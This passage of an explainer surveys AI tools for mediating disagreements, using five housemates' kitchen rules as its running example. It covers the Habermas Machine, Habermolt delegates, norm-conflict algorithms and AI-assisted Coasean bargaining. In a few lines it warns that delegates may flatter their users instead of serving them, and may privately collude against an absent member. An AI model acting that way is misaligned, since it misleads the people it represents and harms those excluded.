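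Three of the winning rule's five scores are also 4s. If 4 means "neither agree nor disagree", Ben, Clara and Eva can live with separate pans but hardly endorse them. An election produces a winner even when the voters are lukewarm, so a mediator should also ask whether each person accepts the result. The scores, like the points in the refund dispute, cannot show that a rule is impossible for someone, as "cook anything" may be for Amina.

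### What the experiments found

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The lead is modest, and the human mediators were a weak comparison because they had no training and came from the same pool as the participants. The difference in speed is more striking, as the machine wrote a statement in seconds while people needed several minutes.

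Revised statements won more approval than the first versions, and the time and effort people had put into them did not explain the difference. Groups also ended up less divided than before. People who only read one another's opinions, with no mediator, did not converge in this way, so something about reading and answering a joint statement seems to have helped. The benefit may not be specific to AI, though, because human mediators increased agreement within groups by about as much.

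The changes were small. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) summarises a public event in Boston where Michael Henry Tessler, one of the lead designers, was asked about deeply polarised topics like Brexit. He replied that opinions on entrenched issues had hardly moved. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* lists immigration, climate change and universal childcare among the topics. These are contentious, but people can usually meet halfway on the level of a childcare subsidy, which they can't do when the choice is between pork and no pork.

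To test whether the machine favoured the majority, the designers turned the opinions and group statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They found a direction in these numbers that separated "yes" from "no" and checked where each statement lay along it. Most statements fell between the opinions they came from. In the first round, majority and minority views influenced the statements in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the critiques, minority views had more than proportional influence.

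Perhaps this happened because people who like a statement have little to criticise, so most of the detailed requests for changes come from dissenters. Amina, the only person in the kitchen with a religious duty, would welcome it. But the measure tracks where a statement falls between yes and no, not whether it includes anyone's reasons. A statement could lean towards Amina's side by recommending separate pans "for hygiene" without mentioning her faith.

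The designers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The simulated election contributed most to people's approval, more than the special training of the model that wrote the candidate statements. Much of the machine's success therefore comes from writing many drafts and predicting which one people will like, whereas a human mediator with a few minutes can write only one or two.

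The explainer describes one session on compulsory voting. The machine's first winning statement was mostly against making people vote, but it added a proposal that no participant had made, that the government should find ways to raise turnout without coercion. Four of the five people ended up opposing fines for people who do not vote. The fifth still disagreed and had dropped out by the critique stage. The machine can come up with a good compromise itself, but it can also produce a "group" statement that one member of the group has given up on.

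The designers repeated their main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly whose participants were demographically representative of the United Kingdom. On some topics, the views of separate groups shifted in the same direction. The groups may all have found the better argument, or the machine's statements may all have been biased in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues report no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs, which counts against the second explanation. A replication by an independent team, with professional mediators for comparison, would be a harder test.

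### Participation, equality and deliberation

The designers, Tessler and colleagues, had citizens in mind more than housemates. Their 2026 account begins with the American system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, people worried that the system was unfair to older patients and paid too little attention to medical urgency. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, both doctors and patient groups praised a new formula that weighed ten factors.

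Tessler and colleagues see this as an example of what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democratic decisions are meant to include as many people as possible, give everyone an equal voice, and follow careful thought, but achieving any two of these goals tends to make the third harder to achieve. A national election includes everyone and counts votes equally, but many voters give the issues little thought. Online forums allow open discussion among huge numbers of people, but organised groups can dominate them. Fishkin's own deliberative polls give a representative sample of people balanced information and equal chances to speak in small groups, but they are hard to run for a whole population.

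An AI mediator could work with larger groups than a human mediator can, because it can read a thousand opinions. The amount of text that leading language models can process at once grew roughly a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. However, the experiments involved groups of no more than five people. Tessler and colleagues expect that optimising for the approval of a large crowd might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions included views that nobody held.

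One proposal is for an AI to work in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statement at every stage.

Working in stages has a known weakness, though. If a simple majority decided at each level, six of the ten people at a table could decide its position, six of ten tables could decide a cluster's, and six of ten clusters could decide the whole town's. So 216 people out of 1,000 (6 × 6 × 6) could get their way if they happened to sit at the right tables. The machine looks for common ground, which should make such an extreme outcome less likely, but a view held by a small minority at every table could still be weakened a little at each stage. Residents would need a way to check the final statement against what people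 originally wrote.

On equality, Tessler and colleagues argue for building fairness into each part of the system. The candidate statements should cover the range of opinions, the reward model should predict everyone's ranking equally well, and people should be able to inspect the counting method. A town could, for example, choose a method that gives minorities extra weight. The first two goals are harder to achieve than the third. The original machine did nothing to vary the candidates beyond banning exact duplicates, and its training sample included too few people over 65.

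The machine helps least with careful thought. It does not check whether an opinion rests on a false belief, so if all five housemates wrongly thought that a stock cube was free of pork, it could write a statement about using the cube that they would all endorse. Tessler and colleagues propose adding trustworthy information or an assistant that helps people express themselves. They acknowledge the danger of "cooking the books", since whoever selects the facts can steer the result. They also ask whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions depended on the outcome.

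### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

One project used related methods outside the laboratory. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a series of online dialogues held with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Participants answered questions and responded to each other's answers. The organisers used language models and a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides to produce a set of joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side agreed with them.

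High agreement on both sides is a better standard than a high average, because a large Israeli majority could not make up for Palestinian opposition. But the participants were peacebuilders, who had already chosen to work with people on the other side. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell how much the AI contributed. The project is good evidence that people will use such tools during a war, but it gives us little reason to expect the same agreement between people who refuse to meet.

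### Sending an AI delegate instead

The Habermas Machine still requires everyone to read, write and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates do this for people who are absent. Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine and its predecessor, is on the team.

A Habermolt delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes good enough. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and can add one of its own if it judges that an important position is missing. The site then picks the winning statement by the Schulze method.

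The discussions have no rounds and no automatic end. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of every ranking until the delegates update their rankings. Users can change anything a delegate has written, and the site then recounts the votes. Once a week, each user gets an email about the action by their delegate that another AI model rated most likely to misrepresent them.

By the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 delegates, who had written 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the measure detects no difference in meaning. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with "Technical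 safety governance is".

Delegates with longer notes wrote opinions that were no more distinctive and, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Delegates that users ran outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to each other as those on the site. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model gives its own usual answer to a topic instead of the user's view. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. Even so, a household would have reason to worry if Amina's delegate and Clara's opened with the same sentence about "balancing respect and freedom".

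Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the delegates' opinions and giving a policymaker something to act on. Similarly, "We respect each other's food" is close to what all five housemates think, but Eva still wouldn't know which pot to use.

Delegates make participation almost effortless, but they also let people take part without thinking or listening to each other. Ben's delegate could agree to a kitchen rule with Amina's while Ben is asleep, and he might wake up to a fair agreement without having learned anything about Amina.

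### Does approval amount to understanding?

Ben's position after that night is an extreme case of a problem that critics also find in the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that participants act only four times, writing twice and evaluating statements twice, always alone. Nobody defends an opinion to another person or answers an objection. He argues that the machine treats people's preferences as already formed and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should give people a chance to work out what their preferences ought to be.

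Part of his argument fits the 2022 system better than the later machine. He calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because the 2022 system chose the statement with the highest average agreement. The later machine counts rankings, so it doesn't add up strengths of preference. But his main point applies however the votes are counted, because even a perfectly fair method still chooses a statement by vote.

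Palomo Hernández also argues that the designers misread Habermas, the philosopher they named the machine after. They say Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. On his reading, Habermas meant that people who argue sincerely must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way. They don't have to reach it, and in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". A decision gets its legitimacy from the procedure in which people test each other's claims. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that another critic, Volpe, reached much the same reading in 2025.

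The machine's name matters little, and the objection would still apply under a different name. All five housemates could approve the sentence "Everyone should have a pan they can trust" without learning each other's reasons, and they would need to know those reasons once they bought a dishwasher.

Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experiments' results as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues agree that participants in their format have little opportunity to build trust or empathy because they never meet. But participants can also say what they think without worrying about how others will react. Amina might find it easier to tell a machine that the pans upset her than to tell Eva in person.

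When a philosopher at the Boston event asked whether the machine deliberates in Habermas's sense, Tessler conceded that it is "minimally deliberative". He hoped for hybrid systems that would keep more of ordinary conversation. His description is fair, because people do exchange some reasons through the machine when they read the group statement and answer it in a critique. After the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

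Those answers are encouraging, but people can feel that they have learned about a view and still get it wrong. Rapoport's test would show whether they had understood it. One reader of the LessWrong explainer similarly proposed requiring people to pass a comprehension test on each other's opinions. Another reader said they were building a tool in which people do all the reasoning about the topic and AI only supports the discussion. Both ideas would take longer than 15 minutes, and part of the machine's appeal is its speed.

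The housemates have more time, so their mediator could ask for everyone's reasons before drafting anything and, with each person's permission, print those reasons under the rule.

### Should some disagreements stay open?

Palomo Hernández also makes an objection that would apply even if everyone understood each other perfectly. He draws on a tradition, associated with Hannah Arendt and Chantal Mouffe, that treats conflict as a permanent part of politics. On this view, some interests cannot be reconciled, and a process that must end in agreement leaves no room to record this. Such a process may also make a political choice look like a discovery that nobody needs to question again.

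Keeping a disagreement visible can be worthwhile. Ben thinks that killing animals for food is wrong, and he hopes the others will come to agree. If the statement on the fridge says that "some of us prefer plant-based meals", it presents his moral claim as a matter of taste. Reformers often start with a claim that most people reject. A statement that every member of a slave-owning parliament could endorse would have left out the abolitionists' main point.

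Tessler and colleagues reply that they use "common ground" in a sense borrowed from linguistics, to mean whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement could describe where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would set the agenda for the next discussion. People can also accept a result because the process was fair, even if they still think it is mistaken. The machine's statements are proposals that participants are free to reject.

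This reply works well for the kitchen. The housemates can have only one rule about the pans, but each of the five can keep their own opinion about it. Their statement might read: "Amina and Ben each have a pan that nobody else uses. Ben believes that eating meat is wrong. Clara, Dev and Eva do not. We will look at this rule again in June." The review date also addresses the worry that an agreement settles the question permanently. Habermolt goes further, because its statements can change whenever a user edits a view, but its users exchange even fewer reasons.

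The version of the machine in the experiments wrote in the voice of a group with shared beliefs, and its reward model scored drafts by how much people would like to endorse them, so it was not designed to produce statements like that one. Eva might give a lower rating to any statement that includes Ben's opinion of her cooking, and a draft that left it out would then do better in the simulated election. To get an honest record of disagreement, the designers would have to reward something besides approval, such as whether each person recognises their own view in the text, including the part that the others dislike.

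## Can AI help people live side by side under different rules?

Amina and Ben can leave each other's pans alone without agreeing about God or animals, and they may not even need a statement they both endorse. Neighbours often get on for years while knowing almost nothing about each other's beliefs, because one household's rules rarely affect the other. A mediator could try to keep Amina's and Ben's rules from affecting each other in the kitchen, then deal separately with the ones that still clash.

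### When do two rules conflict?

Two rules conflict if, in some situation, one requires what the other forbids. A permission can also clash with a ban, since nobody can use the permission without breaking the ban. The housemates' rules are compatible if no possible situation forces anyone to break one.

A mediator can look for conflicts by writing every rule in the same form, stating who must, may or mustn't do what, when, where and with which things. Writing the rules out this way shows that Amina's, "no pork in the pans I use", and Clara's, "everyone may cook what they like", conflict only when somebody puts pork in a pan that Amina uses. They can avoid this if Amina has a pan of her own.

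| Rules | Where they conflict | What removes the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Amina: no pork in my pans. Clara: everyone may cook what they like. | Eva fries bacon in a pan Amina uses | A limit on things: one pan is only for Amina |
| Dev: we split the food bill equally. Ben: I don't pay for meat. | The shared bill includes sausages | A limit on scope: the shared bill covers only food that all five eat |
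| Eva: I cook pork for my guests. Amina: no pork on the hob while I cook. | Both cook on Friday at seven | A limit on time: they cook at different hours |
| Ben: nobody cooks meat in this house. Clara: everyone may cook what they like. | Anyone cooks meat | Nothing, unless someone gives up part of a rule |

A meat-free Monday may be a sensible compromise, but it would not make the two rules in the last row compatible. They would clash less often, but Ben's rule would still be broken on the other six days and Clara's on Monday.

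Checking the rules in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose Amina, Ben and Eva each want a cupboard for their own pans, and the kitchen has two cupboards. Any two of these rules can be followed together, but all three can't. If the housemates had 20 rules, there would be 190 pairs to check and more than a million combinations. Software can check these quickly once the rules are written down. Writing them down correctly takes longer, and the mediator needs the interviews to do it.

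The mediator also needs to check whether a narrower rule is still the rule the person cares about. If it kept adding exceptions to Clara's rule, for the pan, the hob, the oven, Fridays and the smell of bacon, she would reasonably say that she no longer had a rule.

Separate pans also suit some moral frameworks better than others. Amina's rule mostly governs what she does herself, while Ben's, in its strongest form, applies to everyone. Ben could object that the arrangement treats diet as a personal matter, when a pig's death is no more Eva's private business than beating a dog would be. A mediator that looks for compatible norms will therefore tend to favour people whose rules apply only to themselves, and it should tell Ben so.

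### Can a program sort out the rules?

Computer scientists have tried to automate mediation for devices that answer to several parties. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The family's rules require it to tell the parents and not the police, the law requires it to call the police, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law demands otherwise. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea into a procedure with up to four steps. The program first checks whether the parties' own conclusions agree. If they don't, it sets their arguments against each other and works out which survive. Next it pools the parties' rules, so that a fact established by one party's rule can trigger another's. It applies its own rules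 about whose view takes priority only if a dilemma remains. Pooling can create dilemmas as well as resolve them. In an example about a smart speaker, it revived old dilemmas and added a new one, but it resolved them all when the researchers replaced one legal duty with a permission.

*Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, describes a method for choosing a set of rules to enact from a list of possible ones. The rules in the set may not exclude or repeat each other, and the set should serve the values that the society ranks highest. Their earlier method gave each rule a score and added up the scores, which let what they call mediocre norms outweigh a more important one. Suppose a rule reserving a pan for Amina scores 5. It excludes three rules that make life slightly easier, such as sharing all the pans and keeping only a few, and each of these scores 2. The three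 rules win by 6 to 5, even if the household ranks religious freedom far above convenience. Instead of using scores, the newer method ranks rules by the most important values they promote, then ranks sets of rules by their best members, so Amina's pan comes first.

Both designs specify how to turn a ranking of values into a decision, but the household has no shared ranking, because Amina puts faith first and Clara puts freedom first. Serramia and colleagues assume that somebody supplies the society's order of values, and Liao and colleagues listed the source of that order as a challenge for future research. Someone still has to write the 2023 adviser's rules about whose view prevails, and the adviser acts as an arbitrator when it applies them.

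*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2025) also aims to keep the most important and relevant norms when they can't all be kept. Graph colouring sorts things into groups so that no two that conflict are in the same group. The housemates could use the basic technique without deciding what is most important. If they listed the meals they wanted to cook and marked which ones couldn't be cooked at the same time, a program could find the smallest number of time slots they needed. It wouldn't help them decide whether the house should be meat-free.

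### Could AI delegates bargain over the rest?

The economist Ronald Coase took a different approach to such conflicts in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), which considers activities with side effects on other people, such as a factory's smoke. If everyone involved could bargain at no cost and knew who had which rights, they would make every deal that left them all better off. The factory might pay its neighbours to put up with the smoke, or they might pay it to stop. In practice, it takes time and money to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Economists call these transaction costs, and Coase stressed that they are rarely low enough for such deals.

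In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that AI could reduce the time, effort and money that bargaining takes. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines a future with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), in which everyone has an AI delegate that knows their preferences in detail. It might know that you can stand loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, and it could negotiate with millions of other delegates in moments.

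In his main example, your child has asthma and the driver of a diesel lorry wants to use your street. Your delegate announces a price for the fumes. The lorry's delegate compares it with the cost of another route, then either pays you and your neighbours or sends the lorry round. If a woman in labour needs to reach the hospital, the delegates drop the price to zero, because her neighbours want her to get there. A council's traffic ban could not distinguish these cases so finely.

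Krier calls for two ways of deciding. In the market mode, the outcome depends on what people are willing to pay. In the democratic mode, everyone's vote has equal weight, whatever their wealth. He suggests the market for things like delivery routes and equal votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. But in his example of an ugly building that would spoil a neighbourhood, the developer's delegate looks for the price at which every homeowner would agree. It seems hard to say which mode a dispute belongs in, and the choice may decide who wins. Dev might see the kitchen as a matter of costs, while Ben sees it as a matter of principle.

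Krier expects delegates to start with small disputes, such as roommates' disagreements over chores. So suppose the kitchen is open to all food and Ben wants to pay the others to agree to make it meat-free. Eva would accept £25 a month, Clara £20, Amina £10 and Dev £5, a total of £60.

Any of the four could hold out for more, since Ben needs them all. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each member privately enters the lowest sum they would accept and software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members then do best to enter their true minimum, because everyone receives the same clearing price and exaggerating only risks losing the deal.

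That is too optimistic for a group in which everyone has to agree. If all four receive the same amount, it must be at least £25 to satisfy Eva, so Ben has to pay £100 instead of £60. Eva can also raise the payment by entering a higher amount. If she enters £30, all four get £30, provided that Ben can afford £120. Paying each person only what they ask for reduces the total to £60, but then all four have a reason to ask for more.

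Krier adds two safeguards against people who name absurd prices. They could lose voting weight or pay a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price they claim. People who block a deal could also have to compensate everyone who would have gained from it. With a 5 per cent fee, Clara would pay £1 a month for an honest claim of £20 and £10 for an inflated claim of £200, which might discourage her from bluffing. But if Amina said honestly that no sum would make her share her pan with pork, her fee would have no upper limit, so the system would treat her firm conviction as the most extreme bluff.

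### A neutral mediator between the delegates

In 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketched several tools for coordination that could come sooner. In one, people tell their delegates what they want, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator run by a trusted third party. Each delegate checks with its user when it is unsure about something important. The mediator receives private information from all sides without passing it on, looks for deals that everyone would think well of, and sends back proposals.

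Preparing each housemate separately leaves one of them to make the first offer and look weak. Delegates could fix this in the kitchen dispute. Eva's delegate could tell the mediator that she would happily cook pork at her sister's flat twice a month, and Ben's could say that he would cook for all her other guests. This works only if nobody with a stake in the dispute controls the mediator.

According to the sketches, current systems aren't secure enough for high-stakes negotiations, and nobody yet knows how to make a delegate serve a person's real interests instead of flattering them. Confidential deals can also harm outsiders. Tools that help housemates coordinate could help companies fix prices, and four housemates' delegates could privately agree on a kitchen rule at the fifth person's expense. Forethought suggests starting with low-stakes matters such as the office thermostat.

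*Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, a reply to Krier, also argues that there is no need to wait for artificial general intelligence, and questions whether personal delegates are the right approach. That doubt seems reasonable for five people sharing a kitchen, because they can already find each other and talk, and may mainly want help thinking of options.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI assistance in each game. Such games can show how people use an adviser, a coach or a delegate to get a better deal, but the players don't have to live together afterward.

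### Why people would mislead the mediator

A neutral mediator still depends on what people tell it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this limits any bargaining procedure. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to themselves, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and no outsider puts in money, no procedure can guarantee that they will make every worthwhile deal.

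For example, Ben wants to pay Eva not to cook pork this Saturday. Cancelling would cost her between £0 and £100 and is worth between £0 and £100 to him, with every amount equally likely. They each name a price. If Ben's offer is at least as high as Eva's demand, she cancels and he pays her the amount halfway between the two.

Eva has a reason to ask for more than her true cost, and Ben has a reason to offer less than he would really pay. In the standard solution to this game, each names the figure that is best for them given how the other behaves:

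Eva's demand = ⅔ × her cost + £25

Ben's offer = ⅔ × his value + £8.33

If cancelling costs Eva £40 and is worth £55 to Ben, she asks for about £52 and he offers £45. They make no deal, although a price of £47 would have left both better off. They reach a deal only when his value exceeds her cost by at least £25, which happens 28 per cent of the time, although a deal would be worthwhile 50 per cent of the time. The deals they miss are the less valuable ones, so on average they still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case.

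The problem comes from a conflict of interest, so a faster negotiator doesn't remove it. A loyal delegate would keep Ben's offer short of his true limit. One that always revealed that limit would cost him money, and he might replace it. Forethought accepts that people will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and hopes to make those opportunities rare or hard to spot.

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when a deal needs everyone's consent, the chance of reaching it can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the deal is worthwhile. This is more likely to be a problem for Krier's neighbourhood plan than for the kitchen.

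The theorem is about money, but the same problem arises when a mediator weighs values. If the mediator protects religious duties but not dislikes, Dev has a reason to claim falsely that his objection to mushrooms is religious. The interviews described earlier could make a false claim harder, though not impossible, to keep up, because Dev would have to explain how he applies it in other parts of his life.

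### The richer Ben gets his way

Even if everyone told the truth, Ben could not afford a meat-free kitchen, which he cares about more than anything else in the house. The others want £60 a month in total to accept it, and he can spare only £40 after rent, so Eva goes on cooking pork.

Now suppose Ben gets a better job. Nobody's convictions have changed, but he can now pay the £60, and the kitchen becomes meat-free. Economists would call both results efficient, because in each case nobody is willing and able to pay for a change. But the amount Ben will pay depends on how much money he has as well as how much he cares about animals, so the mediator can't tell from his offer how much he cares.

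The result also depends on who starts with the right. Suppose the lease had banned meat. The others would then have to buy Ben's consent, and even the poorer Ben might refuse anything less than £90, since his income limits what he can pay but not what he can demand. If the others could raise only £60, the kitchen would stay meat-free. Without that clause, the same five people, with the same incomes and convictions, would allow meat.

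Krier recognises the difficulty. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, and notes that people tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He therefore calls the choice of starting rights constitutional, and would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He also proposes vouchers so that poor people can afford a delegate. Vouchers would improve the bargaining done for them, but even a delegate as good as a rich person's would have less to spend.

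Equal votes remove the effect of wealth. Ben would lose the vote on a meat-free kitchen by 4 to 1 whatever he earned. But Clara, Dev and Eva could also vote by 3 to 2 that anyone may use any pan, which would leave Amina unable to cook. She needs protection from majorities as well as from rich housemates. The household could agree in advance that some things, such as each person's ability to prepare food they are allowed to eat, are neither for sale nor up for a vote, and then bargain or vote about the rest. Ben's wish for a meat-free house would not get this protection. Leaving it out is a moral choice, and Ben would see it as one.

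### Things people refuse to sell

Bargaining assumes that a person would accept the change if offered enough in return. Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for values, religious or not, that people refuse to trade for money or comfort. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied such values among Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Participants read about hypothetical peace deals that required their side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right to return.

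For some people, no benefit could justify the concession. When the researchers added a material benefit to the deal, these people became angrier and more supportive of violence. They reacted less badly when the other side also gave up something it held sacred, even though this brought them no material gain.

The answers concerned imaginary deals in a long war, so we should be careful about applying them to a dispute over a kitchen. But they suggest that offering Amina £20 a month for the use of her pan could make things worse. A concession that required Eva to compromise somewhat on her own convictions might do more good. For example, Eva could offer not to cook pork during Ramadan and say that she knows what the month means to Amina. The offer would have to come from Eva herself, because it would mean much less if a delegate had worked it out and sent it while she was asleep.

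Krier agrees that his system cannot price everything, but his examples are pandemics and weapons that could destroy a civilisation. He leaves those to the state. Religious people may also be unable to put a price on their duties, and such duties are far more common than ways to cause a pandemic, so a system of delegates would encounter them every day.

Putting a price on inconsiderate behaviour can also make people less considerate. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. If Eva paid £2 each time she left a greasy hob, she might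 no longer feel she owed anyone an apology.

### Who checks the pan?

People also have to keep an agreement after they make it. Krier relies on courts to enforce contracts, with automated help from reputation systems and escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part. He thinks software could often verify compliance almost immediately. This is plausible for a lorry, whose route leaves a record, but less so for Amina, because she can't tell from a clean pan whether someone fried bacon in it while she was at work.

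A camera over the hob would show a housemate whether the others had kept to the agreed terms, but it would also film everyone who cooked. Forethought has sketched an AI auditor that would examine private records, report only whether the terms were kept, and delete the data, but rates it among the harder tools to build. Forethought also imagines cheap AI adjudicators for contract disputes, and notes that current systems struggle with conflicting evidence about what happened in the physical world. If the rulings were binding, the housemates would also give up the freedom to refuse a proposal.

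Someone who controls the enforcement is even harder to hold to an agreement. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot credibly promise to respect a bargain, because nobody can force them to keep it. If only Dev's name is on the lease, he can agree to the cooking hours in May and threaten to evict Amina in June. Krier hopes that public records would discourage powerful people from breaking promises, but this would work only if the people they made promises to had somewhere else to go or someone to complain to.

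Small communities have often managed shared resources without much outside enforcement. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed people to send only as many cows to the shared mountain pasture as they could feed through the winter, and anyone could check by counting the cows. In the systems that lasted, the users usually had a say in the rules, the monitors were users or answered to them, penalties started small, and there was an inexpensive way to settle disputes.

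Krier cites Ostrom alongside Coase as evidence that people can solve such problems from the bottom up, but her work gives less support to his market mode. The villagers of Törbel had a fixed rule that was simple enough to remember and check, rather than a new price for every cow, and they dealt with the same neighbours every year. The kitchen is more like Törbel than like a market for road space. Marking Amina's pan with red tape would make mistakes easy to spot, and whoever used the pan by accident could buy a new one. An AI could keep the list of rules, point out a new conflict when somebody bought a dishwasher, and remind everyone of the review in June.

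### Would cheaper bargaining make people better off?

Governments have started to take an interest in AI delegates. Alex Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes AI as "collapsing" transaction costs and imagines agents as people's faithful representatives. Economists are more guarded. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to search, communicate and write contracts. They also expect some market designs that had worked only in theory to become practical, because enforcement will be cheaper and information about preferences will be better.

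But Shahidi and colleagues also say that agents could create new frictions. If sending an application or an offer takes no effort, everyone may send thousands and overwhelm the recipients. Firms may find new ways to obscure their prices. Using an agent can make sense for each person and still leave everyone worse off, especially when agents' actions affect outsiders or the agents are imperfectly aligned with their users. They treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

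A reader of Krier's essay argued that when complaining takes some effort, a complaint shows that the person cares. Nobody doubts that Amina is serious when she washes her own pan at six in the morning to be sure of it. If delegates complained effortlessly about every smell and noise, the housemates would find it harder to tell which complaints mattered.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to do better when preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from schools to the age of the building. The buyer may be unable to describe them all, and the agent may misunderstand some of what it is told. Agreeing on rules for a kitchen shared by five people with different moral frameworks is more like buying a house. A delegate would need to know when to ask, and with Amina's duties it should probably ask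 almost every time.

Krier expects AI delegates to catch on first with thermostats and chores, while Shahidi and colleagues expect them to start in markets where people already hire agents, such as property and recruitment. Housemates don't hire a lawyer to negotiate over a frying pan, partly because they can easily talk it over themselves. Delegates are attractive in a city of millions because they save people the work of negotiating, but five housemates have little of that work to save.

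### Living apart, and the right to leave

If Ben can't accept a kitchen where people cook meat, and Clara can't accept one where they don't, they could live in different houses. Robert Nozick made this idea a political ideal in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any one community to be best for everybody, so utopia should be a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities with very different ways of life. A community may set strict rules for its members, but it may not impose its vision on outsiders. Ben could move into a vegan house, and the house could also ban leather shoes as long as all its members had joined voluntarily.

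Chandran Kukathas developed a more radical version in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictured a free society as a sea with many islands, each with its own authority, under arrangements for mutual toleration. In his view, a community doesn't have to treat its members as a liberal would. Its authority depends on members accepting it, and their main protection is the freedom to leave. Krier's system has firmer outer limits. The law restricts what any company's agents may do, and within the law, the company's terms restrict what each user can ask of them.

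AI could make such a society work better by helping people find each other. Forethought's sketches include a matchmaking tool that would learn what people want, search for others who fit and suggest introductions. It might find Ben four vegans with a spare room. But it would need a lot of information about all of them, and someone could use the same information to harass or exploit them.

If Ben leaves, he has to find another house, and he may also lose his deposit and live further from work. Someone who leaves a close religious community may lose their family, their job and most of the people they know. Kukathas accepted that people can lose a great deal by leaving, but argued that they can still be free to do it. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin replied in 2002 that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In some communities, girls get less schooling than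 boys, marry young and learn from childhood that a good woman stays, so they may not realistically be able to leave even if they have the right to.

The problem is hardest with children, who did not choose their community and can't leave it. Nozick thought they should know about other ways of life before deciding whether to stay, but he recognized that their parents may want to keep that knowledge from them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas argued in a partial dissent that the court should have asked the children what they wanted.

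If Ben raised a daughter in the vegan house, she would live under rules that he had chosen and she had not. An AI delegate could in principle speak for her in the house's negotiations, or tell her how other families eat. But Ben would probably choose the delegate, pay for it and decide what it was allowed to discuss with her.

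## Can an AI help a person choose the rules they live by?

If Ben raised a daughter in the vegan house, he would be choosing her rules for her, but it is less clear that he chose his own. Suppose he gave up animal products at university, when most of his friends did, and has never worked out exactly what his rule covers. An AI could help him work that out. But if it did the work for him, he might end up with a better rule that was no more his own than the old one.

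### What makes a rule your own?

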